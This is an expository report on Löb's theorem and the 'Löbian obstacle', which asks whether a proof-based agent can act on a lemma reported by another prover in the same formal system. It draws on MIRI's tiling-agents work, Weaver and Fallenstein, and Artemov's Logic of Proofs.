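# Naturalistic trust: can a reasoning agent use a lemma proved by another machine?

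## Formal proof, provability and Löb's theorem

Naturalistic trust is a reasoner's ability to give a result from an outside system the same weight as the same result from an equivalent part of itself. For a reasoner that works by formal proof, the main obstacle is Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from Martin Löb's *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin* (1955). The theorem is about sentences of the form "if this statement has a proof, then it is true". If a proof system proves only true statements, all such sentences are true, but Löb showed that the system can prove one of them only when it can prove the statement itself. Most of the logic needed to explain why goes back to Kurt Gödel's work of 1931.

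### Formal systems and Peano arithmetic

A formal system consists of a precisely defined language, a set of axioms, and rules of inference that yield new sentences from old ones. A proof is a finite list of formulas in which every line is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of the rules, and the last line is the theorem. The definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* also requires that an algorithm be able to decide whether a given formula is an axiom and whether a given step applies a rule correctly. A clerk or a computer can therefore check a written proof mechanically, line by line, without knowing what the symbols mean.

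Peano arithmetic, or PA, is the standard formal system for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its language has a symbol 0, a mark ′ for "the next number" (so 0′ is 1 and 0′′ is 2), signs for addition, multiplication and equality, and the usual logical vocabulary of "not", "if … then", "for all" and "there exists". A few basic axioms govern the arithmetical symbols. For example, one states that 0 does not come next after any number, and two others give the rules for addition, x + 0 = x and x + y′ = (x + y)′. PA also has an induction axiom for each property that the language can express, stating that if 0 has the property, and the number after x has it whenever x does, then every number has it. There are infinitely many induction axioms, but checking whether a given sentence is one of them is routine.

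A proof that 1 + 1 = 2 looks like this:

1. x + y′ = (x + y)′, for all x and y. (An axiom.)
2. 0′ + 0′ = (0′ + 0)′. (Line 1, with 0′ for x and 0 for y.)
3. x + 0 = x, for all x. (An axiom.)
4. 0′ + 0 = 0′. (Line 3, with 0′ for x.)
5. 0′ + 0′ = 0′′. (Line 2, after replacing 0′ + 0 by its equal from line 4.)

Logicians write PA ⊢ A, and say that "PA proves A", when a proof of the sentence A from PA's axioms exists, even if nobody has ever found it or written it down.

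Finding proofs is much harder than checking them. A machine can list all the proofs in PA, so it will eventually reach a proof of any given theorem. But if a sentence is not a theorem, a machine searching for its proof will run forever, and no algorithm can decide in general whether a sentence is a theorem.

### Proofs as numbers

The sentences of PA are about numbers, and its vocabulary contains no words for sentences or proofs. Gödel got round this by coding. The method gives every symbol a number and then packs a string of symbols into a single number by means of prime powers. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel Numbering*, the symbol 0 has number 1, the mark ′ has number 2, and the equals sign has number 5. The formula 0 = 0 then corresponds to the sequence 1, 5, 1, and its code is

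2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2 × 243 × 5 = 2430.

Decoding works because every number above 1 has exactly one factorisation into primes. For example, 18 equals 2¹ × 3², so it codes the sequence 1, 2, which is the expression 0′. The codes grow quickly (0′ = 0′ is already 47,643,750), but nobody has to compute them in practice. It is enough that a fixed routine could convert expressions to codes and back. A proof is a sequence of formulas, so it gets a number in the same way.

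Once proofs are coded as numbers, "is a proof of" becomes a relation between numbers, which the language of PA can express. A proof is correct if each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines, and the coding turns this into an arithmetical condition. The formula Prf(p, a) expresses "p is the number of a proof of the formula with number a". For any two particular numbers p and a, PA proves Prf(p, a) if p codes such a proof, and proves its negation if not.

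Putting "there is a number p such that" in front of Prf(p, a) gives the sentence "some proof of A exists", which this report writes □A. □A is a sentence of arithmetic, of the same kind as "there is a prime number greater than 100". Unlike Prf(p, a), it cannot always be settled by a single calculation. If a proof of A exists, a calculation with that proof's number will establish □A, but if none exists, no single calculation will establish that, since there are infinitely many candidates to rule out.

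### True, provable, provably provable

Three claims about a sentence A are easy to confuse. The first is that A is true, which depends on how the natural numbers are. The second is that PA proves A, which depends on whether a certain finite list of formulas exists. The third is that PA proves □A, which means that PA has a proof whose last line is the coded sentence "some proof of A exists".

A true statement is not always provable in Peano arithmetic (PA). Goodstein's theorem, a good example from ordinary mathematics, states that every sequence of natural numbers of a certain kind eventually reaches 0. Reuben Goodstein proved it in 1944 using methods that go beyond PA, and in 1982 Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that PA cannot prove it. The theorem is therefore true even though the sentence "some proof of Goodstein's theorem in PA exists" is false.

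If PA proves A, then PA also proves □A, by the calculation just described. The converse needs an assumption about PA. If PA proves □A, and PA proves only true sentences, then □A is true, meaning that a proof of A exists. Someone reasoning about PA from outside may well accept that assumption. Löb's theorem settles the separate question of whether PA's own axioms suffice for the corresponding step.

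### The derivability conditions

The proof of the theorem needs only three facts about □, which logicians call the derivability conditions. Löb's paper lists five conditions, but the main argument uses these three. They appear here in the order given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, though some authors swap the last two.

- **D1.** If PA ⊢ A, then PA ⊢ □A. Whatever has a proof, provably has a proof.
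- **D2.** PA ⊢ □(A → B) → (□A → □B). If "A implies B" has a proof and A has a proof, then B has one.
- **D3.** PA ⊢ □A → □□A. If A has a proof, then "A has a proof" has a proof.

D1 holds because a proof of A has some definite number p, and PA can verify by calculation that p codes a proof of A, so PA can prove that such a number exists. D2 holds because joining the two proofs end to end and adding one line gives the required proof, and this argument is simple enough for PA to carry out in coded form. D3 is the reasoning behind D1 carried out inside PA. Löb justifies it by noting that □A means that some number has a mechanically checkable property, and that PA can prove, for each statement of this kind, that if it holds then it has a proof.

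D1 permits writing □A beneath A only when A is a proved line with no outstanding assumptions. It should not be replaced with the sentence A → □A, which fails when A is Goodstein's theorem, because A is then true and □A is false.

Arbital's *Löb's theorem* notes that the theorem applies to any predicate that meets the three conditions. A system whose notion of proof fails one of them may escape the theorem. The way "provable" is defined also matters. In 1936, J. Barkley Rosser devised a roundabout definition that picks out exactly the same sentences as the ordinary one, provided the system is consistent, but the argument below does not work for it.

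### A sentence about its own provability

The remaining ingredient is a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then A". Löb's construction uses a substitution trick to define L without circularity, even though L occurs in its own description.

Consider formulas that contain one variable, a. For any number n, let s(n) be the number of the formula that results from taking formula number n and writing the numeral for n in place of its variable. Computing s(n) is mechanical, so PA can talk about it. Now take the formula

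"if the formula with number s(a) is provable, then A".

This formula has a number of its own; call it f. Write f in place of the variable, and the result is the sentence

"if the formula with number s(f) is provable, then A".

Call that sentence L. By definition, the formula with number s(f) is the result of taking formula number f and writing f for its variable, which is L itself. So L is equivalent to "if L is provable, then A", and PA can prove the equivalence. The same construction works for any property that PA can express, and the general result is called the diagonal lemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions that the lemma gives a provable equivalence between L and a statement about L's number, which is weaker than sameness of meaning. The proof needs only the equivalence.

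### The proof of Löb's theorem

**Löb's theorem.** If PA ⊢ □A → A, then PA ⊢ A.

Löb describes a paradox at the end of his paper that is useful to see before the formal proof. Let B be the sentence "If this sentence is true, then so is A", where A is any sentence. Suppose B is true. Then its "if" part is satisfied, so A is true. This shows that if B is true, then so is A, which is what B means. So B is true, and therefore A is true. The same argument works for any A, so it makes every sentence true, and it doesn't use negation.

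If we replace "true" with "provable", the argument fails at one step. Assuming L is provable, we can conclude that A is provable, but not yet that A holds. The hypothesis □A → A supplies the missing step. In the full argument below, every numbered line is a theorem of PA, given that PA ⊢ □A → A.

1. L ↔ (□L → A). This is the equivalence from the construction of L.
2. L → (□L → A). This is the left-to-right half of line 1.
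3. □(L → (□L → A)). Line 2 is a theorem, so by D1 it is provably provable.
4. □L → □(□L → A). D2 distributes the box in line 3 over the implication. In words: given a proof of L, there is a proof of "if L is provable, then A".
5. □L → (□□L → □A). D2 again, now applied to the right-hand side of line 4.
6. □L → □□L. This is D3.
7. □L → □A. Line 5 asks for both □L and □□L before it yields □A, and line 6 gives the latter from the former.
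8. □L → A. Line 7 leads from □L to □A, and the hypothesis leads from □A to A.
9. L. Line 8 is the right-hand side of line 1, so L follows from it.
10. □L. Line 9 is a theorem, so D1 applies.
11. A. This follows from lines 8 and 10.

Lines 1 to 7 hold for every sentence A, true or false. The hypothesis that a proof of A can be relied on is used only from line 8, and it lets us go from "L would give a proof of A" to an actual proof of A.

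The converse of Löb's theorem is trivial. If PA proves A, it also proves □A → A, because a theorem follows from any premise. So PA proves □A → A for exactly the sentences A that it proves.

Löb's theorem requires that PA *prove* □A → A. The truth of □A → A alone does not guarantee that A is true. For example, let A be 0 = 1, and assume that PA has no proof of 0 = 1. Then □A is false, so □A → A is true, but A is false. PA can also prove a version of the theorem, □(□A → A) → □A, in which the premise is again that the implication is provable.

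Löb was answering a question that the logician Leon Henkin had posed in 1952. Gödel had studied a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability and shown that PA, if consistent, does not prove it. Henkin asked whether PA proves a sentence H equivalent to its own *provability*. If H is equivalent to □H, then PA proves □H → H, and so by Löb's theorem PA proves H. The paper's anonymous referee, who turned out to be Henkin, suggested the general form of the result.

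### Gödel's second incompleteness theorem

A system is consistent if it does not prove both a sentence and its negation. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, so PA is consistent exactly when it has no proof of 0 = 1. The language of PA can express this as ¬□(0 = 1), where ¬ means "not".

**Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.** If PA is consistent, then PA does not prove ¬□(0 = 1).

If PA is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency. Gödel proved this using his unprovable sentence, but it also follows from Löb's theorem. Suppose PA proves ¬□(0 = 1), which states that PA is consistent. A false antecedent makes an implication true, so PA also proves □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1. This is the hypothesis of Löb's theorem with 0 = 1 for A, so PA proves 0 = 1 and is inconsistent.

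Conversely, Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose PA proves □A → A, and add ¬A to PA as a new axiom. The enlarged system proves ¬□A, which says that PA has no proof of A. But if PA has no proof of A, then adding ¬A to PA leads to no contradiction, so the enlarged system has in effect proved its own consistency. Gödel's theorem also applies to the enlarged system, so that system must be inconsistent. Since adding ¬A to PA produces a contradiction, PA proves A. Some readers find this proof easier to believe than the one that uses L.

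Non-standard models give another way to picture what PA is missing. These structures satisfy PA's axioms, as the natural numbers do, but they also contain "infinite" elements that come after all the ordinary numbers. In some of these models, an infinite element satisfies the formula for "codes a proof of 0 = 1", although no ordinary number does. This element does not code a real, finite proof, but PA's axioms do not rule it out, so PA cannot prove ¬□(0 = 1).

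### Soundness, and why one may believe it

A system is *sound* if everything it proves is true. Soundness implies consistency, because a sentence and its negation cannot both be true, but a consistent system may be unsound. For example, if PA is consistent, then by Gödel's theorem it does not prove ¬□(0 = 1), so it remains consistent when □(0 = 1) is added as an axiom. The extended system proves the falsehood that PA has a proof of 0 = 1.

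One might hope to express PA's soundness in PA by a single sentence, "every provable sentence is true". The language has no word for "true", however, and a theorem of Alfred Tarski's shows that no formula of arithmetic can do that word's job for all arithmetical sentences. The next best thing is to write out the claim separately for each sentence A:

□A → A.

This infinite collection is the soundness schema, also called a reflection principle. Löb's theorem determines which of its members PA proves. The table shows three cases, assuming PA is sound.

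| A | Is A true? | Does PA prove A? | Does PA prove □A? | Is □A → A true? | Does PA prove □A → A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 = 2 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Goodstein's theorem | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| 0 = 1 | no | no | no | yes | no |

Every entry in the fifth column is "yes", and the same would be true of any row one added. If PA proves A, then A is true by soundness, and so is the implication □A → A. If PA does not prove A, then □A is false, which makes the implication true. Yet PA proves the implication only in the first row, where it adds nothing to what PA already proves. The usual logics of knowledge take "if someone knows A, then A is true" as a basic principle, but PA does not prove the corresponding principle about its own provability for every A.

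The usual argument that PA is sound starts from its axioms, which are true of the natural numbers. For example, adding 0 to a number changes nothing, and if a property holds for 0 and always passes from one number to the next, it holds for every number. The rules of inference never lead from truths to a falsehood, so every line of a proof is true, including the last. Most mathematicians find this argument convincing, and it is hard to see why anyone would reject it while accepting PA's theorems as facts about numbers.

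The argument cannot be carried out within PA, because it refers to the truth of arbitrary lines in arbitrary proofs, and PA's language cannot express that general notion of truth. It can be carried out in a richer system such as set theory. This may not reassure a sceptic, since anyone who doubts PA has more reason to doubt set theory, which, if consistent, also cannot prove its own consistency. The objection is fair, but Gödel's theorem concerns only what is derivable in a given system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that the theorem leaves open whether one can show a system's consistency by some other conclusive argument.

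There is such an argument for the consistency of PA, at least, and it needs much less than full set theory. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved PA consistent using a form of induction that extends past the natural numbers, along the infinite ordinals up to one called ε₀. By Gödel's theorem, PA cannot prove this induction principle, but even mathematicians who are wary of infinite sets can accept it, because it deals only with a concrete, well-defined class of ordinals.

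## The argument that the agent cannot use the lemma

Mathematicians lose little in practice when PA fails to prove its own soundness, because they can believe in its soundness on other grounds, but a machine that acts only on what it can prove in PA has no other grounds. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff drew attention to this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, a draft paper released in June 2013 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit. Two analyses came out of a MIRI workshop that December. Fallenstein (2013), in *Naturalistic trust among AIs*, described a machine that comes across a theorem prover and tries to use its results. The mathematician Nik Weaver (2013) treated the same problem more formally in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*.

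Few real machines act only on proofs, so the restriction needs a reason. Yudkowsky (2013) gives one in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the post announcing the draft. It concerns programs that rewrite their own code many times. If each rewrite carries an independent 1 per cent chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in a hundred rewrites is about 63 per cent. Proofs do not accumulate risk in this way, because their conclusions are as reliable as the axioms, however many proofs came before. Yudkowsky grants that the paper is very far from how a realistic AI would work. He compares it to describing a perfect chess player with unlimited computing power, which is a long way from building IBM's Deep Blue, though anyone who cannot do it is confused about chess. A critic replied under the post that there are too many conceivable designs for an AI, and that work on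 any one formal model will probably turn out to be irrelevant. Yudkowsky answered that a definite model at least lets people state what it cannot do.

### A pump and a display

Suppose an agent controls a pump, and let X be the action of starting it. A short routine, R, takes the sensor readings, coded as a single number, and returns a pressure setting. PA proves that R finishes on every input. The pump's casing holds at any setting below 100. The designers' one rule is that the agent may start the pump only after proving in PA that doing so is safe. A *licence* is a sentence whose proof permits an action, so the licence for X is the sentence "X is safe".

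The agent would like to have this lemma:

**A:** for every input, routine R returns a value below 100.

The agent can easily prove that A implies that X is safe. Proving A is harder, because the agent cannot try all of the infinitely many possible inputs. While still searching for a proof, it notices another machine in the room, the prover. The prover also works in PA, and its display shows a sentence only when it has just completed a proof of that sentence. The agent inspects the prover carefully and becomes convinced that it works this way. Then A appears on the display.

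This is Fallenstein's set-up, apart from the pump. In Weaver's version, the agent builds the prover as an assistant and programs it to alert the agent when it has proved something the agent can act on. The argument is the same whether the agent built the prover or found it.

The agent also has its own proof-searching subroutine. If that subroutine had proved A, the agent would have written A down as a theorem and started the pump. The prover follows the same rules and has proved the same sentence, so an agent with naturalistic trust would give the prover's result the same weight and start the pump.

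### The argument in steps

1. The agent reasons in PA, and starts the pump only if it has proved that X is safe.
2. The prover reasons in PA, and displays a sentence only after completing a proof of it.
3. The agent knows that the prover works in this way.
4. The display shows A.
5. The agent can therefore conclude □A, the sentence "some proof of A exists in PA".
6. To get from □A to A, the agent needs the sentence □A → A, which is an instance of the soundness schema.
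7. By Löb's theorem, PA proves □A → A only if it proves A. So PA does not give the agent the schema as a general rule.
8. The report therefore does not give the agent A, and without A it has no proof that X is safe.

Premises 1 to 4 are empirical, and steps 5 to 8 are logical. The premises describe how two machines work, what one of them knows and what a display shows, and an engineer could find any of these premises false for a particular pair of machines. The agent's belief that A makes the pump safe is also partly empirical, since it depends on facts about the casing.

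The problem arises even when every empirical premise is true. Weaver explicitly grants the agent perfect knowledge that its assistant reasons correctly within the system, meaning that it follows the rules of PA without error. Inspecting the assistant more closely can only confirm what the agent already accepts. The agent still cannot prove that what follows from the rules of PA is true.

Step 5 mixes observation with arithmetic, and the language of PA cannot describe displays. Fallenstein remarks that the formal details can be filled in. One way is to let the agent add □A as a premise, based on what it has seen. If the agent can then derive A from PA and this premise, PA alone proves □A → A by the deduction theorem, and therefore proves A by Löb's theorem.

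The agent might try to derive "X is safe" directly, without first deriving A. It has a proof that A implies that X is safe, so by D1 it can prove that this implication is provable. From this and □A, D2 gives □(X is safe). But the licence is "X is safe", without the box. To remove the box, the agent would need another instance of the soundness schema, for "X is safe".

### What the agent is missing

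Löb's theorem does not prevent the agent from proving A. If the prover worked correctly, a proof of A exists, and the agent's own search will eventually find it, although this may take far longer than anyone can wait. PA also proves □A → A whenever it proves A, so the theorem does not rule out that sentence either.

The display shows A, so PA proves A and hence also proves □A → A. The agent could look for a proof of that implication and combine it with □A to get the lemma, but this would not save it the search for a proof of A. The easiest way to prove □A → A is usually to prove A first. If the agent found some other proof, it could use the argument for Löb's theorem to convert that proof, by a fixed mechanical procedure, into a proof of A that doesn't use the report.

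The agent needs a general rule that takes it from □A to A when it does not yet know whether A is true. A reader of Fallenstein's post lost sight of this while working through the false equation 3 × 5 = 35. The reader asked why it matters whether PA can prove "if 3 × 5 = 35 is provable, then 3 × 5 = 35" when nobody expects PA to prove the equation. Another reader suggested replacing the equation with a conjecture we would like to settle. Someone who learned that the conjecture was provable would want to conclude that it was true, but a reasoner confined to PA has no rule for doing so.

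In the case of the pump we can say precisely what the agent is unable to exclude. Suppose A is false. Then R returns 100 or more for some input. Running R on that input is a finite calculation, so PA can prove the result, and therefore proves that A is false. But according to the report PA also proves A, so PA is inconsistent. The agent can carry out this whole argument in PA, and it arrives at the following theorem:

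□A → (A or PA is inconsistent).

The agent accepts □A, so to use the lemma it only needs to know that PA is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

### A prover with a weaker system

So far the agent and the prover have used the same system. The difficulty goes away if the agent reasons in set theory while the prover still uses PA. Set theory can carry out the usual argument for PA's soundness, so it proves □A → A for every sentence A of arithmetic, where □ still means provability in PA. When the lemma appears on the display, the agent concludes that PA proves A, then that A is true, then that X is safe, and it starts the pump.

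An agent that uses a stronger system than PA has the same trouble with reports from provers that use the same system. Others made this point to a reader of Fallenstein's post who had naturally concluded that any serious AI needs a stronger system. Löb's theorem also holds for set theory, with □ meaning provability in set theory. An agent that uses set theory can believe a prover that uses PA, but two machines that both use set theory have the same problem as two that both use PA. Whatever system the agent uses, it can accept bare reports in general only from provers whose soundness that system proves, and a consistent system never proves its own soundness.

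For any fixed finite list of its axioms, PA also proves every sentence of the form "if A follows from these axioms, then A", a result that goes back to work by the logician Andrzej Mostowski in 1952. Any one proof in PA uses only finitely many axioms, so if the display showed A together with a list of the axioms used in its proof, the agent could infer A without seeing the proof. It would first have to prove that those axioms are sound, but the work this takes does not depend on the length of the prover's proof. Weaver's claim that only a line-by-line account of the proof could convince the agent is therefore slightly too strong for PA. The agent does need the list, because without it the agent knows only that A follows from some finite set of PA's axioms, which is what □A means.

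### Three related demands

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff discuss naturalistic trust alongside three other things that we would expect a rational agent to do but that Löb's theorem makes difficult. The four are easy to confuse because in each case the agent knows a fact about provability and wants to infer a fact about the world.

*Indefinitely tiling trust* concerns agents that build other agents. In the abstract that Yudkowsky posted, "tiling" agents are agents that approve the construction of highly similar agents, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. Suppose our agent considers building a successor, a second machine that will control the pump and act on its own proofs. The agent does not know which actions the successor will consider, so it has to establish beforehand that any action the successor proves safe is safe. This requires a general guarantee, whereas using the lemma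 on the display requires only the instance for A. Trust tiles indefinitely if each successor can approve a successor of its own, without end and without the agents having to use weaker and weaker systems. *Tiling Agents*, a reference page on LessWrong, the discussion site where much of this debate took place, calls the inability to form such trust the "Löbian obstacle".

*Reflective trust* concerns the agent's own proofs. In Weaver's version, the agent finds a short argument that A is provable, and may even have an algorithm that would certainly produce the proof, but the proof is too long to write out in practice. As in the case of the display, the agent has □A but cannot infer A. Here, however, □A comes from the agent's own reasoning, so the agent, as Weaver puts it, "cannot even trust itself".

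*Reflectively coherent quantified belief* concerns general statements. Suppose the agent has proved that, for every number n, PA proves that n has a certain property. One would expect it to conclude that every number has the property. Weaver shows that if PA is consistent, it cannot always take this step. Consider the property of not being the code of a proof of 0 = 1, and reason within PA about an arbitrary number n:

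- If n does not code such a proof, a mechanical check confirms this, so PA proves that n has the property.
- If n does code such a proof, PA is inconsistent and proves everything, including that n has the property.

Either way, PA proves that n has the property. PA also proves that, for every n, there is a PA proof that n has the property. If PA also proved that every n has the property, it would prove its own consistency, contrary to Gödel's second theorem. The same reasoning applies to any consistent system that includes PA and has a mechanically checkable set of axioms.

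The agent could lose more in this last problem than in naturalistic trust. When the display shows A, a proof of A exists, and the agent could find it with enough time or luck. In Weaver's example, if PA is consistent, the general statement has no proof, even though each of its instances has one.

### Why the refusal seems odd

Weaver's agent can still use the lemma if it retrieves the proof from its assistant and checks every line. Weaver finds it puzzling that the agent has to do this even though it knows in advance how the check will turn out. Fallenstein, who credits the idea to Yudkowsky, says the agent treats a proof checked in its own head differently from one checked in its environment.

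This distinction might be reasonable if the agent were a different kind of thing from its environment. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) call such agents "dualistic" in *Embedded Agency*. One of their examples is a person playing a video game, who sees the game only through the screen, acts on it only through the controller, and never has to think about himself as part of it. Another is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal learner, which is uncomputable but deals only with computable environments. An "embedded" agent is part of the world it acts on and is made of the same sort of parts. Our agent is embedded, and its proof-searching subroutine is software running on hardware, just as the prover is. An engineer could connect the two machines with a cable and make the prover a component of the agent. The prover would still do the same computation, and it is hard to see why the cable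 should give its results more weight.

A reader of Fallenstein's post raised a similar difficulty about a single machine. An AI running on a laptop finds a proof of some statement and records on the hard drive that a proof exists. The owner restarts the laptop, and the program reads the record. Is the record part of the AI's own reasoning, or a report from another reasoner? The reader also imagined many people running the same program on different laptops, with one copy asking another a question. The code the copies share does not determine which results count as a given copy's own.

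The agent has not proved that its own subroutine is sound, either. It writes down whatever the subroutine proves because its designers built it that way. We saw that, given the report, the only possibility the agent cannot exclude is that PA is inconsistent. But if PA were inconsistent, it would prove every sentence, and a proof of A by the agent's own subroutine would be no evidence that the pump is safe. The agent would still start the pump because of that proof. So the doubt applies equally to both machines, but it stops the agent from acting only when the proof comes from the prover.

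One reader told Fallenstein that this is a problem only in the sense that gravity is a problem for someone who wants to lift something. The reader argued that people and machines make mistakes, so one should treat other reasoners' results as less than certain, and ideally one's own as well. This is sensible advice about provers that may be faulty, but the argument that the agent cannot use the lemma assumes a prover that makes no mistakes. And a reasoner that doubted its own results as much as it doubted equally reliable results from elsewhere would be treating the two alike, as naturalistic trust requires.

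The agent's designers let it act on its proofs because they believe what PA proves. That belief is just as good a reason to rely on A when the proof comes from the prover, but the agent reasons in PA and cannot derive that what PA proves is true.

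## Seeing a proof and being told that one exists

Suppose the prover displays the lemma A and also prints its proof. Once the agent has checked every line, it has an ordinary proof of A and can start the pump without the soundness schema. In the language of PA, this case differs from the bare report by one quantifier.

### Explicit and existential soundness

Write p:A for the arithmetical formula "the number p codes a proof of A". For any particular number p and any sentence A, PA proves

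p:A → A.

Nogina (2014), in *On a Hierarchy of Reflection Principles in Peano Arithmetic*, shows this by cases. If p codes a proof of A, then PA can prove A by following that proof, so it proves the implication p:A → A. If p does not code a proof of A, PA can refute p:A by calculation, and it again proves the implication because the premise is false. Logicians call this principle *explicit reflection*. Gödel noticed it in 1938, but his lecture was not published until 1995. By then Sergei Artemov and Thomas Strassen had found the principle independently, as Artemov (2025) recounts in *Non-Compact Proofs*.

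The agent lacks the sentence □A → A, "if some p codes a proof of A, then A". This is equivalent to "for every p, if p codes a proof of A, then A". PA proves the implication for each p separately, but the proof differs from number to number. If p codes a proof of A, the PA proof is that coded proof; otherwise, it is a calculation showing that p codes no such proof. A proof in PA has finitely many lines, so it cannot combine all of these proofs to establish the general statement.

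PA cannot carry out the argument for an unspecified p either. The second case causes no trouble. In the first, PA would have to assume that p codes a proof of A and conclude that A is true, which is the implication we were trying to prove. PA can conclude only that A is provable. Gadsby (2025) notes in *Properties of Selector Proofs* that PA proves that every sentence of the form p:A → A is provable, but cannot derive the general statement from this. Nogina (2014), in *On Logic of Formal Provability and Explicit Proofs*, traces the gap to non-standard models, where p may be one of the "infinite" elements that code no real proof.

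It also matters who checks the proof. Suppose the agent receives the number p but leaves the checking to a second prover, which reports that it has proved in PA that p codes a proof of A. The agent now knows □(p:A) and needs □(p:A) → A to conclude A. Nogina shows that this principle, taken for all p and A, is equivalent over PA to the consistency of PA, so PA does not prove it if PA is consistent. To see why, let A be 0 = 1 and let p be any number that does not code a proof of it. PA refutes p:(0 = 1), so a proof of p:(0 = 1) would make PA inconsistent. Each further report about a report requires a strictly stronger assumption, but all of these are weaker than the soundness schema. Nogina writes only about arithmetic, and applying her theorem to a second prover is an extrapolation.

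### The logic of proofs

Explicit reflection is one axiom of the Logic of Proofs, a formal system that Artemov introduced in 1995. The system solved a problem that Gödel had left open in 1933. Gödel had considered reading the box of the modal logic S4 as "provable". S4 has the axiom □F → F and a rule that allows one to put a box in front of any theorem, so it proves □(□F → F). If the box meant provability in PA, then taking 0 = 1 for F would give the false result that PA proves its own consistency.

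Two questions followed: which logic does describe provability in PA, and what kind of provability does S4 describe? Robert Solovay answered the former in 1976 with a logic called GL, which has Löb's theorem as an axiom. Artemov answered the latter by replacing the box with names for particular proofs. In his system t:F means that t is a proof of F, and the axioms, besides those of ordinary propositional logic, are these:

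- **Application.** s:(F → G) → (t:F → (s·t):G). The term s·t names the proof that results from combining s and t.
- **Proof checker.** t:F → !t:(t:F). The term !t names a proof that t is a proof of F.
- **Sum.** s:F → (s+t):F, and t:F → (s+t):F. The term s+t names a proof of everything that s or t proves.
- **Explicit reflection.** t:F → F.

The application and proof-checker axioms are versions of D2 and D3 in which the proofs have names. The agent needs explicit reflection, which has no counterpart among the derivability conditions. Let s be the agent's proof that A implies that X is safe, and let t be the prover's proof of A. By application, s·t is a proof that X is safe. By explicit reflection, X is safe, so the agent has its licence. When the agent was told only that a proof of A existed, the same reasoning established only □(X is safe).

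Artemov also proved that every theorem of S4 becomes a theorem of the Logic of Proofs if one replaces each box with a suitable term. A reasoner may therefore use the principle "what I have proved is true" freely, as long as it can name the proof each time.

Only part of Löb's theorem still holds when we name proofs explicitly. Nogina shows how to turn any proof of □F → F into a proof of F, which is the explicit content of the theorem. But if we also replace the box inside □F → F with a named proof, the theorem fails. PA proves u:(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 for every number u, and this does not yield a proof of 0 = 1. Löb's argument depends on the claim that *some* proof exists, without specifying which one.

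### A proof too long to read

An agent that has a printed proof can check it instead of searching for one. The search might never end in practice, but the agent can see in advance how much there is to check. Proof assistants benefit in the same way when they accept certificates from outside programs.

Explicit reflection does not make that task smaller. When p codes a proof of A, the two-case argument gives a PA proof of p:A → A that contains the entire coded proof. If a reliable machine has run the check and shown the agent that p:A holds, the agent may take p:A as an observed premise, but to derive the implication this way it still has to write out the proof of A.

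In Weaver's case of reflective trust, the agent cannot even check the proof of A, because it is too long to write out, but a short argument shows that it exists. Weaver does not give an example of such a sentence. Gadsby's paper contains a method for constructing them, which goes back to Gödel's work on the lengths of proofs.

Let T(n) be a tower of n twos, so that T(3) = 2^(2^2) = 16 and T(4) = 2¹⁶ = 65,536. T(5) already has 19,729 digits. The diagonal lemma provides a sentence G(n) that is equivalent to "no number up to T(n) codes a proof of G(n)". If PA is consistent, three things hold for each n:

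1. G(n) is true. If it were false, some number up to T(n) would code a proof of it. PA would then prove G(n), and it would also refute G(n) by a finite calculation, so it would be inconsistent.
2. PA proves G(n), because checking every number up to T(n) is a finite calculation. But since G(n) is true, every proof of it has a code larger than T(n).
3. PA has a short proof of □G(n). If G(n) is true, the calculation proves it. If it is false, then some number codes a proof of it. Either way, a proof exists. PA can give this argument for all n at once, and applying it to a particular n takes little extra work.

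Codes grow much faster than the proofs they encode, but a tower of ten twos is so large that no physical computer could store a proof of G(10). The proof of □G(10), however, would fit in an ordinary book. Gadsby concedes that such sentences are artificial and would like to see natural examples, so it is unclear how often a working agent would meet this problem.

Nogina's results show that PA proves t:□A → A whenever t is a proof of □A, but they don't give the agent a usable proof of G(10). The justification assumes that PA is 1-consistent, which means roughly that PA never proves that a number with some checkable property exists when there is none. Artemov's *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024) points to the same assumption in the step from "provably provable" to "provable". If t is the short proof of □G(10), PA does prove t:□G(10) → G(10). But the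 agent can verify t:□G(10) quickly, so a short proof of the implication would give it a short proof of G(10), and none exists. Every proof of the implication is therefore too long to write down. Rohit Parikh studied a rule that permits a reasoner to write A once it has proved □A. That rule would avoid this problem, but it is not one of PA's rules.

### A bound on the complexity of the induction axioms

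The prover could also report more than the fact that a proof exists but less than the whole proof. As we saw, a list of the axioms used is enough, because PA proves the soundness of any finite list of its own axioms. Instead of that list, the prover could report a number n that limits the complexity of the induction axioms in the proof. Logicians measure a formula's complexity by counting how often blocks of "there exists" and "for all" alternate at its front. For each n ≥ 1, PA with induction restricted to formulas of complexity n follows from a finite list of axioms, so PA proves the soundness of each of these fragments.

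No arithmetical formula expresses truth for all arithmetical sentences, but for each n there is a formula Trₙ that expresses truth for sentences of complexity at most n. The construction starts with sentences that a calculation can settle. To express the truth of a sentence with one more block of quantifiers, one puts those quantifiers in front of the truth formula for the simpler sentences. For every sentence F of complexity at most n, PA proves that Trₙ holds of F if and only if F.

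Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, sets out how PA uses these formulas. In the simplest case, the prover's bound n covers every formula in its proof. PA then argues as follows:

1. Every axiom in the proof satisfies Trₙ.
2. The rules of inference never lead from formulas that satisfy Trₙ to one that does not.
3. By induction on the number of lines, every line of the proof satisfies Trₙ, including the last line, A.
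4. Therefore A.

If the bound covers only the axioms, the intermediate steps may contain more complex formulas. Gentzen's method, which can be carried out in PA, converts any such proof into one whose formulas are no more complex than the axioms and the conclusion.

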